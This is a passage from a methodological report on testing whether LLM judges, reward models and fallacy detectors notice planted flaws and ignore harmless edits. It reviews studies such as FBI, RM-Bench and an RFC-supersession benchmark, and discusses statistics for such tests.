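A scorer can rate each version separately or see both and choose the better one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods on four open models, the largest of which were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers took pairs of answers, rewrote the one that a model had rated lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the model judge the pair again. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the side-by-side verdicts, but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

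When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the models gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when rating each answer separately, but produced a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when comparing them.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores are more reliable, which seems right for control edits. But these results measure invariance and don't show whether the scores are sensitive to flaws, because a model that gives most answers a 6 will also give a 6 to an argument with a subtle flaw. The researchers also note that separate scoring can make subtle differences hard to distinguish.

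Showing a scorer both versions together can also make the test too easy, because the words that differ stand out. A writing tutor, by contrast, sees only one version of a student's essay. The test should therefore present arguments as the scorer will receive them in use. A reward model rates each text alone, so it should score the two versions separately. A judge that picks the better of two drafts should be tested on both versions side by side and allowed to answer "no difference", so that it can respond correctly to control edits.

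### Both orders and repeated runs

LLM judges often favour a text because it comes first, or because it comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this for 21 judges by showing them pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders. A judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of this, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

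A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in that study. But in a dataset of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the texts. Haiku chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one.

The tester should therefore run every pair in both orders, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did, and give the scorer credit only if it prefers the base argument both times. Scoring arguments one at a time avoids position preferences, but the order in which the instructions list the possible scores can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

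A model can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. The pairs were close, and the models ran at a setting that allows random variation, so other tests may need fewer runs. But the two versions in a contrast set are also close, often differing by only a few words.

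More runs don't correct a systematic error, because a judge that consistently misses a flaw will miss it in every run. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position preferences, yet their verdicts were among the most repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

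The model must also stay the same throughout the test. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors, and the average essay score shifted in all five cases, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a developer updates the model after it has scored the base arguments but before it scores the flawed versions, the resulting shift in scores could look like a reaction to the flaws.

### Separate scores for logic and rhetoric

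To find out whether a scorer reacted to the logic or the rhetoric, testers can ask for separate scores for how well the premises support the conclusion and how persuasive the argument is. But scorers often let a general impression influence every score, which is known as the halo effect.

Asking for each score in a separate request reduces this effect. In an exploratory test by Sunkavalli, this halved the halo effect in essay scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also had its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main experiments, citing research on halo effects in people and LLM judges.

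Contrast sets make scores for logic and style easier to interpret, because the versions match in length, tone and fluency. A planted flaw should lower the logic score more than the style score. If both fall by the same amount, the halo effect may be responsible, or the edit may have made the text read worse. Persuasiveness is a less clear check than style, since a reader who notices the flaw will probably also find the argument less persuasive.

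### How certain the result is

Suppose that a scorer prefers the base argument in 60 of 100 pairs, with no ties. The approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate, p, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of pairs.

| Result | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 240 of 400 | 60% | 55.2% to 64.8% |

With 100 pairs, the result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and an exact calculation puts the lower end of the confidence interval at 49.7%, just below chance. With 400 pairs, the interval is half as wide and clearly excludes chance.

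The 50% baseline applies only when the scorer makes one forced choice per pair. If it has to choose the base argument in both orders, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so 40% could be a respectable result.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 100 base arguments with four flawed versions each. A scorer that misjudges one base argument may get all four of its pairs wrong. If results within each group always matched, the 400 pairs would give no more information than 100 independent pairs, and the interval would again be 50.4% to 69.6%.

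Repeated runs create the same problem. Running 100 pairs ten times gives 1,000 verdicts, and treating them as independent would shrink the margin from 9.6 points to 3.0 without adding any new arguments. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that this assumption understates the error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another 2026 study found that the standard errors from typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

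The remedy is to resample by base argument:

1. Draw as many base arguments as the set contains, at random, allowing repeats.
2. Include every version and every run of each argument drawn.
3. Calculate R and S.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Chen and colleagues also recommend giving each base argument equal weight when calculating R, because a sentence with several hedges allows several strength edits. If every edit counted equally, sentences with many hedges would dominate the result.

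When two scorers rate the same set, the tester should compare them pair by pair. Suppose that both catch the same 48 of 100 flaws, the first catches 12 more, and the second catches 2 more, for totals of 60 and 50. The paired interval for the 10-point difference is about 3 to 17 points, which favours the first scorer. Treating the results as separate samples would widen the interval to roughly −4 to 24 points, leaving open the possibility that the scorers are equally good. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences whenever a study compares models.

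## Language-model judges and reward models that miss planted flaws

A scorer can miss a planted flaw because it lacks the fact that would expose a false premise. Or it may have the information it needs, from training or from the text, but not check the premise against it. It may also detect the flaw and still give a high score because the argument is long, well formatted or good in other respects. These problems need different remedies. A reference text can help a scorer that lacks facts, but not one that rewards headings and bold type.

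The seven judges of scientific claims in the previous section had an average S of 0.945 but an average R of only 0.319. These figures measure how often the judges missed flaws, but they don't explain why. Four other tests give more evidence about the reasons, although they use errors planted in chatbot answers, research papers and citations rather than in short arguments. All four test how models evaluate a text, whereas LoFa tests whether fallacies change a model's own answers.

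### Factual and reasoning errors in chatbot answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) introduces FBI, a benchmark that tests which errors LLM judges overlook. GPT-4-turbo answered 500 prompts and then wrote altered versions of its answers. Graduate students compared the altered versions with the originals and accepted a flaw only if they thought it deserved a lower score. This produced 1,884 flawed answers in 22 categories, plus 516 answers with harmless changes that served as controls.

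| Ability | Flawed answers | Typical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Spelling mistakes, events out of order, vagueness |
| Factual accuracy | 483 | A wrong name or number, a negated fact, a missing fact |
| Instruction following | 379 | Doing less than the prompt asked, ignoring the required format |
| Reasoning | 494 | Wrong calculations, units or formulas |

The five judges, which included GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, missed more than half of the flaws on average. Doddapaneni and colleagues used three methods of scoring, and what counted as a miss depended on the method:

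- When the judge scored each answer alone, it missed a flaw if its score stayed the same.
- When it compared the original with the altered answer, it missed a flaw if it didn't choose the original. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders.
- When it scored the altered answer with the original as a reference, it missed a flaw if it gave a perfect score.

The next table gives GPT-4-turbo's results for five of the eleven prompts. A rubric is a written guide to what each score means.

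| Method | Writing flaws missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Control edits passed (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Alone, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Side by side, with an explanation | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 74% |
| Side by side, with a criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
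| With the original as reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

GPT-4-turbo missed far fewer reasoning errors than factual errors, but the reasoning errors were all mathematical. A judge can often find a wrong calculation by redoing it, without outside knowledge. None of the five reasoning categories resembles a missing comparison or a hasty generalisation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect faulty inferences in everyday arguments.

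The judge seems to have missed many of the factual errors because it lacked the relevant knowledge. In the side-by-side comparisons, one of the two answers contained the correct fact, but the judge wasn't told which. It missed between 42% and 63% of the factual errors, depending on the prompt. When the researchers identified the reference answer, it missed only 11%.

Some of this improvement comes from the looser definition of a catch, which counted any score below the maximum. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed at most 5% of the flaws in each ability, but that figure is misleading because the model marked down almost everything, giving a perfect score to only 13% of the control edits.

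Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate gives a fairer comparison. Without a reference, GPT-4-turbo reacted to 46% of factual errors and 29% of control edits, a difference of 17 points. With a reference, it reacted to 89% and 37%, a difference of 52 points, so the reference did help. Llama's difference with a reference was only 12 points.

Subtracting false alarms also casts doubt on another conclusion in the paper. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo did better with simple prompts than with rubrics when it scored answers on their own. The simple prompt caught more of the 1,884 flaws, about 52% compared with 33%, but it also raised more false alarms, 29% compared with 4%. The difference was therefore 23 points for the simple prompt and 29 for the rubric. With the rubric, the judge reacted less to every kind of edit but was no worse at distinguishing flaws from harmless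 changes. One likely reason is that the rubric's scale had only three points, so a small error rarely lowered the score by a whole point. Widening the scale to five points improved detection slightly.

#### Finding an error without lowering the score

Sometimes a judge mentioned an error in its explanation but gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. To measure how often this happened, the researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to check the explanations for reported errors when the two scores were the same.

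Such a judge has the necessary knowledge and has checked the answer, but the error doesn't affect its score. It may treat the error as too minor to penalize, or the scale may be too coarse to reflect it. The students who vetted the flaws had decided that every one deserved a penalty, so the judge's score conflicts with their assessment of how serious the error was.

Detection rose only slightly when errors noted in the explanations also counted as catches, because most of the missed flaws did not appear there either. Even that gain may be overstated, because GPT-3.5-turbo checked them for any mistake, not specifically the planted one, and some explanations may have criticised something else.

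FBI has other limits as a contrast set. GPT-4-turbo wrote the original answers and the flaws and was also one of the judges. For many control edits, a different model paraphrased the whole answer, while a flaw could be a single wrong number, so the false alarm rates may not apply to smaller rewordings. Edits that removed facts or added unrequested material also changed the answer's length. The results cover models from 2024, and none of the later studies discussed below repeated the test on newer judges.

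### When style outweighs correctness

A reward model can miss a flaw without preferring the flawed text, and *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of both failures. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that described the cat as an illustration of superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above the correct sentence's.

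RM-Bench measures this effect by varying style and correctness separately. Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
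| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the style that reward models tend to score higher. In the normal ones, both answers have the same style, and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer has the favored style. A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate in all three groups, so the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard comparisons shows how much style affects a model's scores.

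Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Their abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models under style interference, but this is the hard accuracy of a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four subject areas. That model had the highest overall score, but its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

A model that couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones and had no style preference would score about 50%. A score well below that means the model is choosing wrong answers because of their style. Of the 20 models with the best overall scores, 13 had a hard accuracy below 50%.

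#### Scores from 2026

In *AdaJudge* (2026), Miao, Liang and Du tried to improve reward models by changing how they condense a whole text into one score. They trained three small language models with this method and tested them on RM-Bench. The table compares them with three models from the original study.

| Reward model | Year of test | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
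| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| AdaJudge with Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |
| AdaJudge with Qwen3-4B | 2026 | 91.9% | 76.7% | 43.7% | 70.8% |
| AdaJudge with Phi-3.5-mini | 2026 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% |

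The best AdaJudge model had a higher average than the 2024 leader but a lower hard accuracy. With Phi-3.5-mini, replacing the usual scoring method with AdaJudge raised the average from 58.0% to 59.8% but lowered hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. A model's average can therefore improve even as it depends more on style.

SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy in the table, but it did worse on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, which suggests that it prefers short or plain answers. Hard accuracy alone would not show this, so all three figures are needed.

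Two papers from November 2026 report higher averages. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, reached 76.1% with a model trained to list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial before choosing between them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, reached 75.7% with STEP-GRM, a model that writes its own criteria and compares the answers on each.

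Each score is the highest in its own paper's results, but the general-purpose judges in both comparisons date from 2024, and the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 72.5%. Models available in late 2026 may score higher. Both papers break down their main results by subject area rather than by easy, normal and hard, so these results don't show whether the new models in these papers depend less on style or are just better at recognising correct answers.

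#### How much RM-Bench resembles a contrast set

GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer only for the chat items. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same problem several times and picked one correct and one incorrect answer, which could differ in every step. The safety items compare a refusal with an answer that complies. They were by far the easiest, and the 2024 leader got 95.7% of those comparisons right, which raises its average considerably.

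The chat items are the closest to a planted false premise, but the paper's summary of the data lists only 129 of them. The detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even in the normal comparisons the incorrect answer is about 16% longer on average. A reward model that favours longer answers would lose points there for reasons unrelated to how well it detects false claims.

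Liu and colleagues also examined whether these failures matter when developers use a reward model to train a language model. They compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models with the performance of language models trained with them. The correlation across tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which suggests a link, but four reward models are too few to establish how strong it is.

### Broken reasoning in research papers

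Most of the errors in FBI and RM-Bench are false facts or wrong calculations. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, instead broke the links between evidence and conclusions in full papers on AI and natural language processing. They then tested whether programs that write peer reviews responded to the changes.

The study treats a paper's reasoning as a hierarchy. A method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the findings that the paper presents as its contribution. Soundness has a definition at each level:

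- A finding is sound if all of its conclusions are sound and together support it.
- A conclusion is sound if all of its results are sound and together support it.
- A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly produce it.

A paper is sound only if all of its findings are. A reviewer needs to know the field to judge a method, but mostly needs only the paper itself to judge whether the results support a conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych therefore concentrated on the upper levels, where a reviewer is less likely to miss a flaw for lack of background knowledge.

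#### The edits and the controls

GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's hierarchy, damaged one part of it and changed the text to match. There were three types of flaw:

| Level | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turn a correlation into a cause, reverse cause and effect, or drop a condition | A system that beat certain earlier methods now beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | Add an invented result that the experiments don't support | A 5% gain in accuracy now comes with a further gain of 7% |
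| Result | Negate or weaken a result but keep the conclusion | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

Another model, Phi-4, made four types of control edit: switching sentences between active and passive voice, switching between American and British spelling, adding small language errors, and changing the layout. The language errors could reasonably lower a reviewer's opinion of the writing, but they don't affect the evidence.

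The final set has 133 accepted papers from major conferences, with 391 flawed versions and 540 control versions. Three researchers checked 92 of the flawed versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. Their agreement on this was low (0.20 after correction for chance), so some of the flaws are doubtful, but probably too few to explain why no system responded clearly to them.

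#### How the reviews changed

The researchers tested twelve reviewing set-ups. In nine of them, a general-purpose model (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 or one of two DeepSeek models) wrote a review from a simple prompt or from a conference's guidelines. Of the other three, TreeReviewer divided the work among several specialised agents, while Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer were models trained on peer reviews.

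Each system reviewed the original paper and its altered versions. Dycke and Gurevych then compared the reviews by the number of comments on the research logic, the share of comments that were positive, and the overall score. They expected a flaw to raise the first and lower the other two.

Reviews can change for trivial reasons, so the study compared the changes after planted flaws with those after control edits. None of the twelve systems showed a statistically significant difference on any measure.

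The study also ranked the systems by the size of the difference:

z = |average change after flaws − average change after control edits| ÷ standard deviation of changes after control edits

Averaged over the three measures, z was 0.126 for Reviewer2 and between 0.018 and 0.078 for the others. The formula for z takes an absolute value, which removes the sign, so even these small values don't necessarily reflect harsher reviews of the flawed papers.

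The researchers created an artificial reviewer to check that the measures could detect a reaction. For each altered version of a paper, it paraphrased an existing review of the original. If the version was flawed, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. Its z was 1.702, and all three differences were significant.

This check shows that the study would have detected a system that reacted to every flaw, but it could still have missed one that reacted only occasionally. Suppose a system caught one flaw in ten and lowered its score by a full standard deviation each time. Its average score for flawed versions would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations. With 391 flawed and 540 control versions, a rough calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

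The measures also don't record whether a review identified the planted flaw. If a comment about the false causal claim replaced one about the sample size, the number of comments about research logic would stay the same. Dycke and Gurevych cite an earlier study that counted reviews identifying the error and found that GPT-4o-mini detected around 40% of errors. They attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the types of error, because many in the earlier study depended on background knowledge. How each study counted detections could also explain some of the difference.

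The control edits changed the reviews more than one might expect. In a sample of 48 papers, the researchers compared the points made in reviews of the original and control versions. The share of points from either review that appeared in both was 0.27 for DeepReviewer and 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt, which had the most overlap. This much variation makes it hard to detect a change caused by a single broken inference.

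Some systems may not have received the damaged passage, because the researchers shortened papers that were too long for a model. It is also unclear whether human reviewers would have found the flaws unaided, because the researchers who checked the edits saw them highlighted. Dycke and Gurevych published the study in a journal in 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Outdated documents and matched controls

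In November 2026, Shah, Kakade and Patel used more recent models and a narrower task in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on a document that is no longer in force. In this report's terms, such an answer has a false premise because it treats the old document as current.

The documents were internet standards from a public series called RFCs, whose publisher records which documents replace earlier ones. The researchers built four kinds of item from 48 replacements. Each item pairs a question about which document specified something on a given date with an answer for the judge to check.

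| Item | Document the answer cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An old document, after a newer one replaced it | Reject |
| Control | The newer document, on the same date | Accept |
| Date control | The old document, before the newer one existed | Accept |
| Decoy | A different old document that a newer one has updated but not replaced | Accept |

The judge had to give a reason for each objection, and a fault counted as caught only if the judge identified the cited document as replaced.

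The study's main measure is the difference

discrimination = share of faults caught − share of matched correct answers flagged as outdated

In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so its discrimination was −2 percentage points. It objected to almost every old document without considering the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5.

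The four judges in the main study rarely made this mistake. The next table shows their results against the decoys. The researchers gave them the title, date and abstract of both documents, after removing sentences that stated the replacement.

| Judge | Faults caught | Decoys flagged | Discrimination | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 79 points | 67 to 90 |
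| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 77 points | 65 to 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 58 points | 42 to 73 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 52 points | 35 to 69 |

#### What happened when the record was incomplete

In practice, developers may also give a judge a record of which documents are still in force. When Shah and colleagues supplied a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the faults. But a simple program that looked up each document would have caught all of them, so we can learn little about the judges from this result.

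The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The judges still had the same titles, dates and abstracts. The table shows how many of those 24 faults they caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists the document as in force | Record lists no replacement | Same record, labelled an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
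|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record, and all four declines were statistically significant. The judges still had all the information they had without the record, so missing information can't explain the declines. In almost all missed cases, the judge accepted the answer without objection.

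Replacing "in force" with "no replacement recorded" hardly helped, although the new wording was true. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the catches for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, though the evidence for Claude was weaker after correction for multiple tests. The false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged no decoys with the plain record, but 10 when the record was an unverified note and 8 when there was a warning. This suggests that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two in each case.

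The researchers later allowed judges to report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 reported 2 conflicts, and Gemma 3 and Claude reported none. Gemini had apparently detected many conflicts but left them out when the list of reasons had no place for them. This exploratory test used a single wording, but it shows that the reply format can hide what a judge has detected.

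A second random selection of deleted replacements, which shared 12 of its 24 faults with the first, produced similar losses, so the decline was not an accident of the first selection. But the sample is still small, and in the pilot Claude missed only one of the 11 faults it had caught without a record, apparently because that run deleted different replacements. It would be unwise to rank the judges on these results.

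Catching a flaw doesn't necessarily show that a judge checked carefully. A new RFC often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces, and the judges may have used this resemblance as a clue. They flagged decoys only when the two titles were nearly identical, and when a replacement had a different title, Gemma caught only 2 of 15. Flagging some of the decoys was defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the same protocol and a reader might prefer to cite it.

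### Which explanations the tests can separate

Missing knowledge explains part of the FBI results, since a reference helped GPT-4-turbo detect factual errors. It doesn't explain why the same judges overlooked outdated RFCs that they had identified without the record. It probably doesn't explain the reviewing systems' failure either, because most of the planted flaws contradicted evidence in the paper itself. The edits to full papers don't show whether a system overlooked the evidence, failed to see the contradiction, or saw the contradiction but wrote about something else.

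The RFC results are the best evidence that judges sometimes skip a check they can make. But a judge may have compared the documents and then relied on the record, which would be reasonable if nothing suggested the record was incomplete.

Requiring a model to write out its checks doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared versions of their reward model on a set of human preferences. Training it only to choose the right answer raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. When the researchers also trained it on the individual judgments, accuracy rose to 76.7% for answers and 65.8% for criteria. A language model helped to prepare the reference judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show why a tester shouldn't take a plausible list of checks as proof that the model made them.

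RM-Bench gives the clearest evidence about style because it is the only one of the four tests that varies style and correctness independently. FBI can't rule out style, because changing one fact would leave a judge's score unchanged whether the judge scored only on style or didn't know the fact. Style is a poor explanation for the effect of the incomplete RFC record, because the answers were identical with and without the record.

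A tester could separate these explanations by asking the scorer several questions about the same item in a contrast set of arguments. For the vaccine example with the false figure, the tester could ask the scorer to give the true polio rates, check the argument for errors, and score plain and formatted versions.

| States the true rates | Finds the error when asked to check | Score for the flawed version | Likely explanation |
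|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same as the base argument | It lacks the fact |
| Yes | No | Same as the base argument | It doesn't apply what it knows |
| Yes | Yes | Same as the base argument | It doesn't check unless asked, or it gives the error no weight |
| Yes | Yes | Lower, but a formatted flawed version still beats a plain sound one | Style outweighs the error |

In the third case, the explanation given with the score may show which possibility is right. If it mentions the false figure, the scorer found the error but gave it no weight. If it doesn't, the scorer probably never checked the figure, although the conflicts that Gemini left unreported show that an omission isn't conclusive.

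The tester should ask each question in a separate session. Asking about the polio rates just before requesting a score would prompt the scorer to check them, and it might then catch an error it would miss in normal use.

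## Fallacy detectors that flag sound arguments

A scorer can also mark a sound argument as flawed because it contains words, such as "experts say" and "therefore", that are common in fallacies but also appear in good arguments.

A detector that flags every argument gets a perfect score on a test made only of flawed arguments, so such a test can't reveal that it flags sound ones. Invariance (S) can also miss this problem. If a detector flags both a base argument and its control edit as fallacious, its output hasn't changed, so S counts a success. If it also flags the flawed version, its output still hasn't changed, so the tester records a missed flaw, although the detector's mistake was to flag the base argument. Testers should therefore also report how often a scorer flags the base arguments.

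### Training a detector on 703 pairs

*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) measured these false alarms in a fallacy detector and tried to reduce them. This is a separate paper from the one by Singh, Pathak and Singh. The detector was a fairly small language model (DeBERTa-v3-large) trained on CoCoLoFa, a collection of news comments that covers eight types of fallacy.

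On CoCoLoFa's own test items, the detector caught 87% of the fallacies, and its other reported scores imply a false alarm rate of about 14%. Singh tried it on 300 arguments from other sources, half of them sound. It still caught 84% of the fallacies, but it flagged 64% of the sound arguments. For example, it flagged the argument that studies show exercise is good for the heart, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often".

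To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments in late 2024, each with a valid version and a fallacious one. Singh requested the pairs in batches by fallacy type. For false causes, one sentence had to explain a proven causal mechanism and the other had to assume causation because one event followed another. Singh reviewed every pair, and two raters independently labelled the 100 arguments in 50 randomly chosen pairs. The raters agreed on 84% of the arguments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the intended labels.

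Singh retrained the detector on the CoCoLoFa data plus either one or three copies of the pairs. The last column shows the catch rate minus the false alarm rate.

| Training data | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 126 of 150 (84.0%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) | 20 points |
| With the pairs once | 150 of 150 (100%) | 54 of 150 (36.0%) | 64 points |
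| With the pairs three times | 143 of 150 (95.3%) | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 69 points |

The fall from 64.0% to 26.7% is too large to be due to chance in which arguments were tested, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 72% and 20% to 34%. But on CoCoLoFa's own test items, the retrained detector did almost exactly as well as before, so a test from the same source as the training data would have shown neither the problem nor the improvement.

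These intervals don't cover variation in training. Each version of the detector was trained only once, and a different random seed could give different results. This matters most for the small difference between the last two rows. Singh chose to include the pairs three times after seeing the results on these 300 arguments, so 26.7% may be slightly optimistic.

Most of the 300 arguments came from Reddit, where Singh found them partly by searching for terms such as "ad hominem" and "is this a fallacy?". Singh lightly paraphrased them and added some from educational websites. About 60% of the sound arguments were included because they contained phrases Singh suspected of setting off the detector, such as "experts say". The 64% is therefore not an estimate of how often the original detector would flag sound arguments on Reddit. Two annotators labelled 60 of the 300 arguments and agreed on 88.3%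 of them (kappa 0.77).

The paper doesn't give separate false alarm rates for sound arguments with and without these phrases, so it doesn't show that the phrases caused the false alarms. Control edits would test this more directly. If changing "therefore" to "so" in the exercise argument had removed the flag, that would have shown that the word caused it.

The 40 remaining false alarms included slippery slope arguments backed by evidence and criticism of a source's conflict of interest, which the detector labeled a personal attack. These arguments are sound but have the same form as a fallacy, so even after training on the pairs, the detector evidently didn't classify every such case by its content.

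### Whether the pairs differ only in logic

Singh says the paired arguments differ in logical soundness but share the same topic, structure, length, tone and most of their wording. The published examples don't fit this description. In one pair, the sound argument is that a plant died "because it received no sunlight for two weeks" and that plants need photosynthesis. The fallacious version is that the plant died "shortly after I played rock music, so the music must have killed ...".

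Both versions have sixteen words, but the only phrase they share is "The plant died". The proposed cause changes from darkness, which kills plants, to music, which doesn't. A detector could label both correctly based only on whether the cause is plausible, regardless of whether the evidence supports it.

A closer pair would keep the conclusion fixed:

> The plant in the cupboard died and its twin on the windowsill lived, so the darkness probably killed it.

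> The plant in the cupboard died and its twin on the windowsill died, so the darkness probably killed it.

Darkness is an equally plausible cause of death in both versions, but only the first has a comparison that supports the conclusion.

Another of Singh's pairs comes closer to this. Both versions start from "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours", but one concludes "so he is probably hungry" and the other "so he must be a terrible guitar player". The hedging changes along with the conclusion. In both examples, the fallacious version contains "must" and the sound one doesn't. Two examples can't show how common this pattern is among the 703 pairs, but anyone could count, since the pairs are public.

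It would also be easy to test whether the detector uses the word "must" as a cue. "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he must be hungry" is a reasonable argument, while "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably a terrible guitar player" is still a non sequitur. A detector that relies on "must" would flag the first argument and accept the second.

Loose pairs can still be useful for training, and false alarms did fall, but the loose pairing makes it hard to tell why. The detector may have learned to evaluate inferences, as Singh argues, or it may have learned that plausible statements containing "because" are usually sound. It's also unclear whether pairing mattered, since the detector labels one argument at a time. The paper doesn't compare the detector with a copy trained on the same number of unpaired sound and fallacious arguments from GPT-4. If that copy's false alarms fell as much,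 the improvement would come from the extra examples rather than the close matching.

### How the question changes the false alarm rate

Singh also gave the 300 arguments to two general-purpose models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | 8B: fallacies caught | 8B: false alarms | 70B: fallacies caught | 70B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two defined labels | 98.0% | 9.3% | 98.7% | 18.7% |
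| Yes/no question with four examples | 98.7% | 20.7% | 99.3% | 34.0% |
| Yes/no question alone | 98.7% | 54.0% | 100% | 74.0% |

All three prompts look nearly perfect when tested only on the fallacious arguments, and the last looks marginally the best. But the last prompt is by far the worst on the sound arguments. The smaller model flagged 81 of the 150 sound arguments with that prompt, compared with 14 with the first.

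The last prompt, "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", mentions only one of the two possible answers, which might encourage a model to find a fallacy. But in preliminary trials, Singh also asked whether the argument was valid or contained a fallacy, and the models did about as badly. The best prompt explained that "valid" meant logically sound reasoning. Without that explanation, a model might apply the strict deductive sense of the word, in which very few everyday arguments are valid, though the experiment didn't test this.

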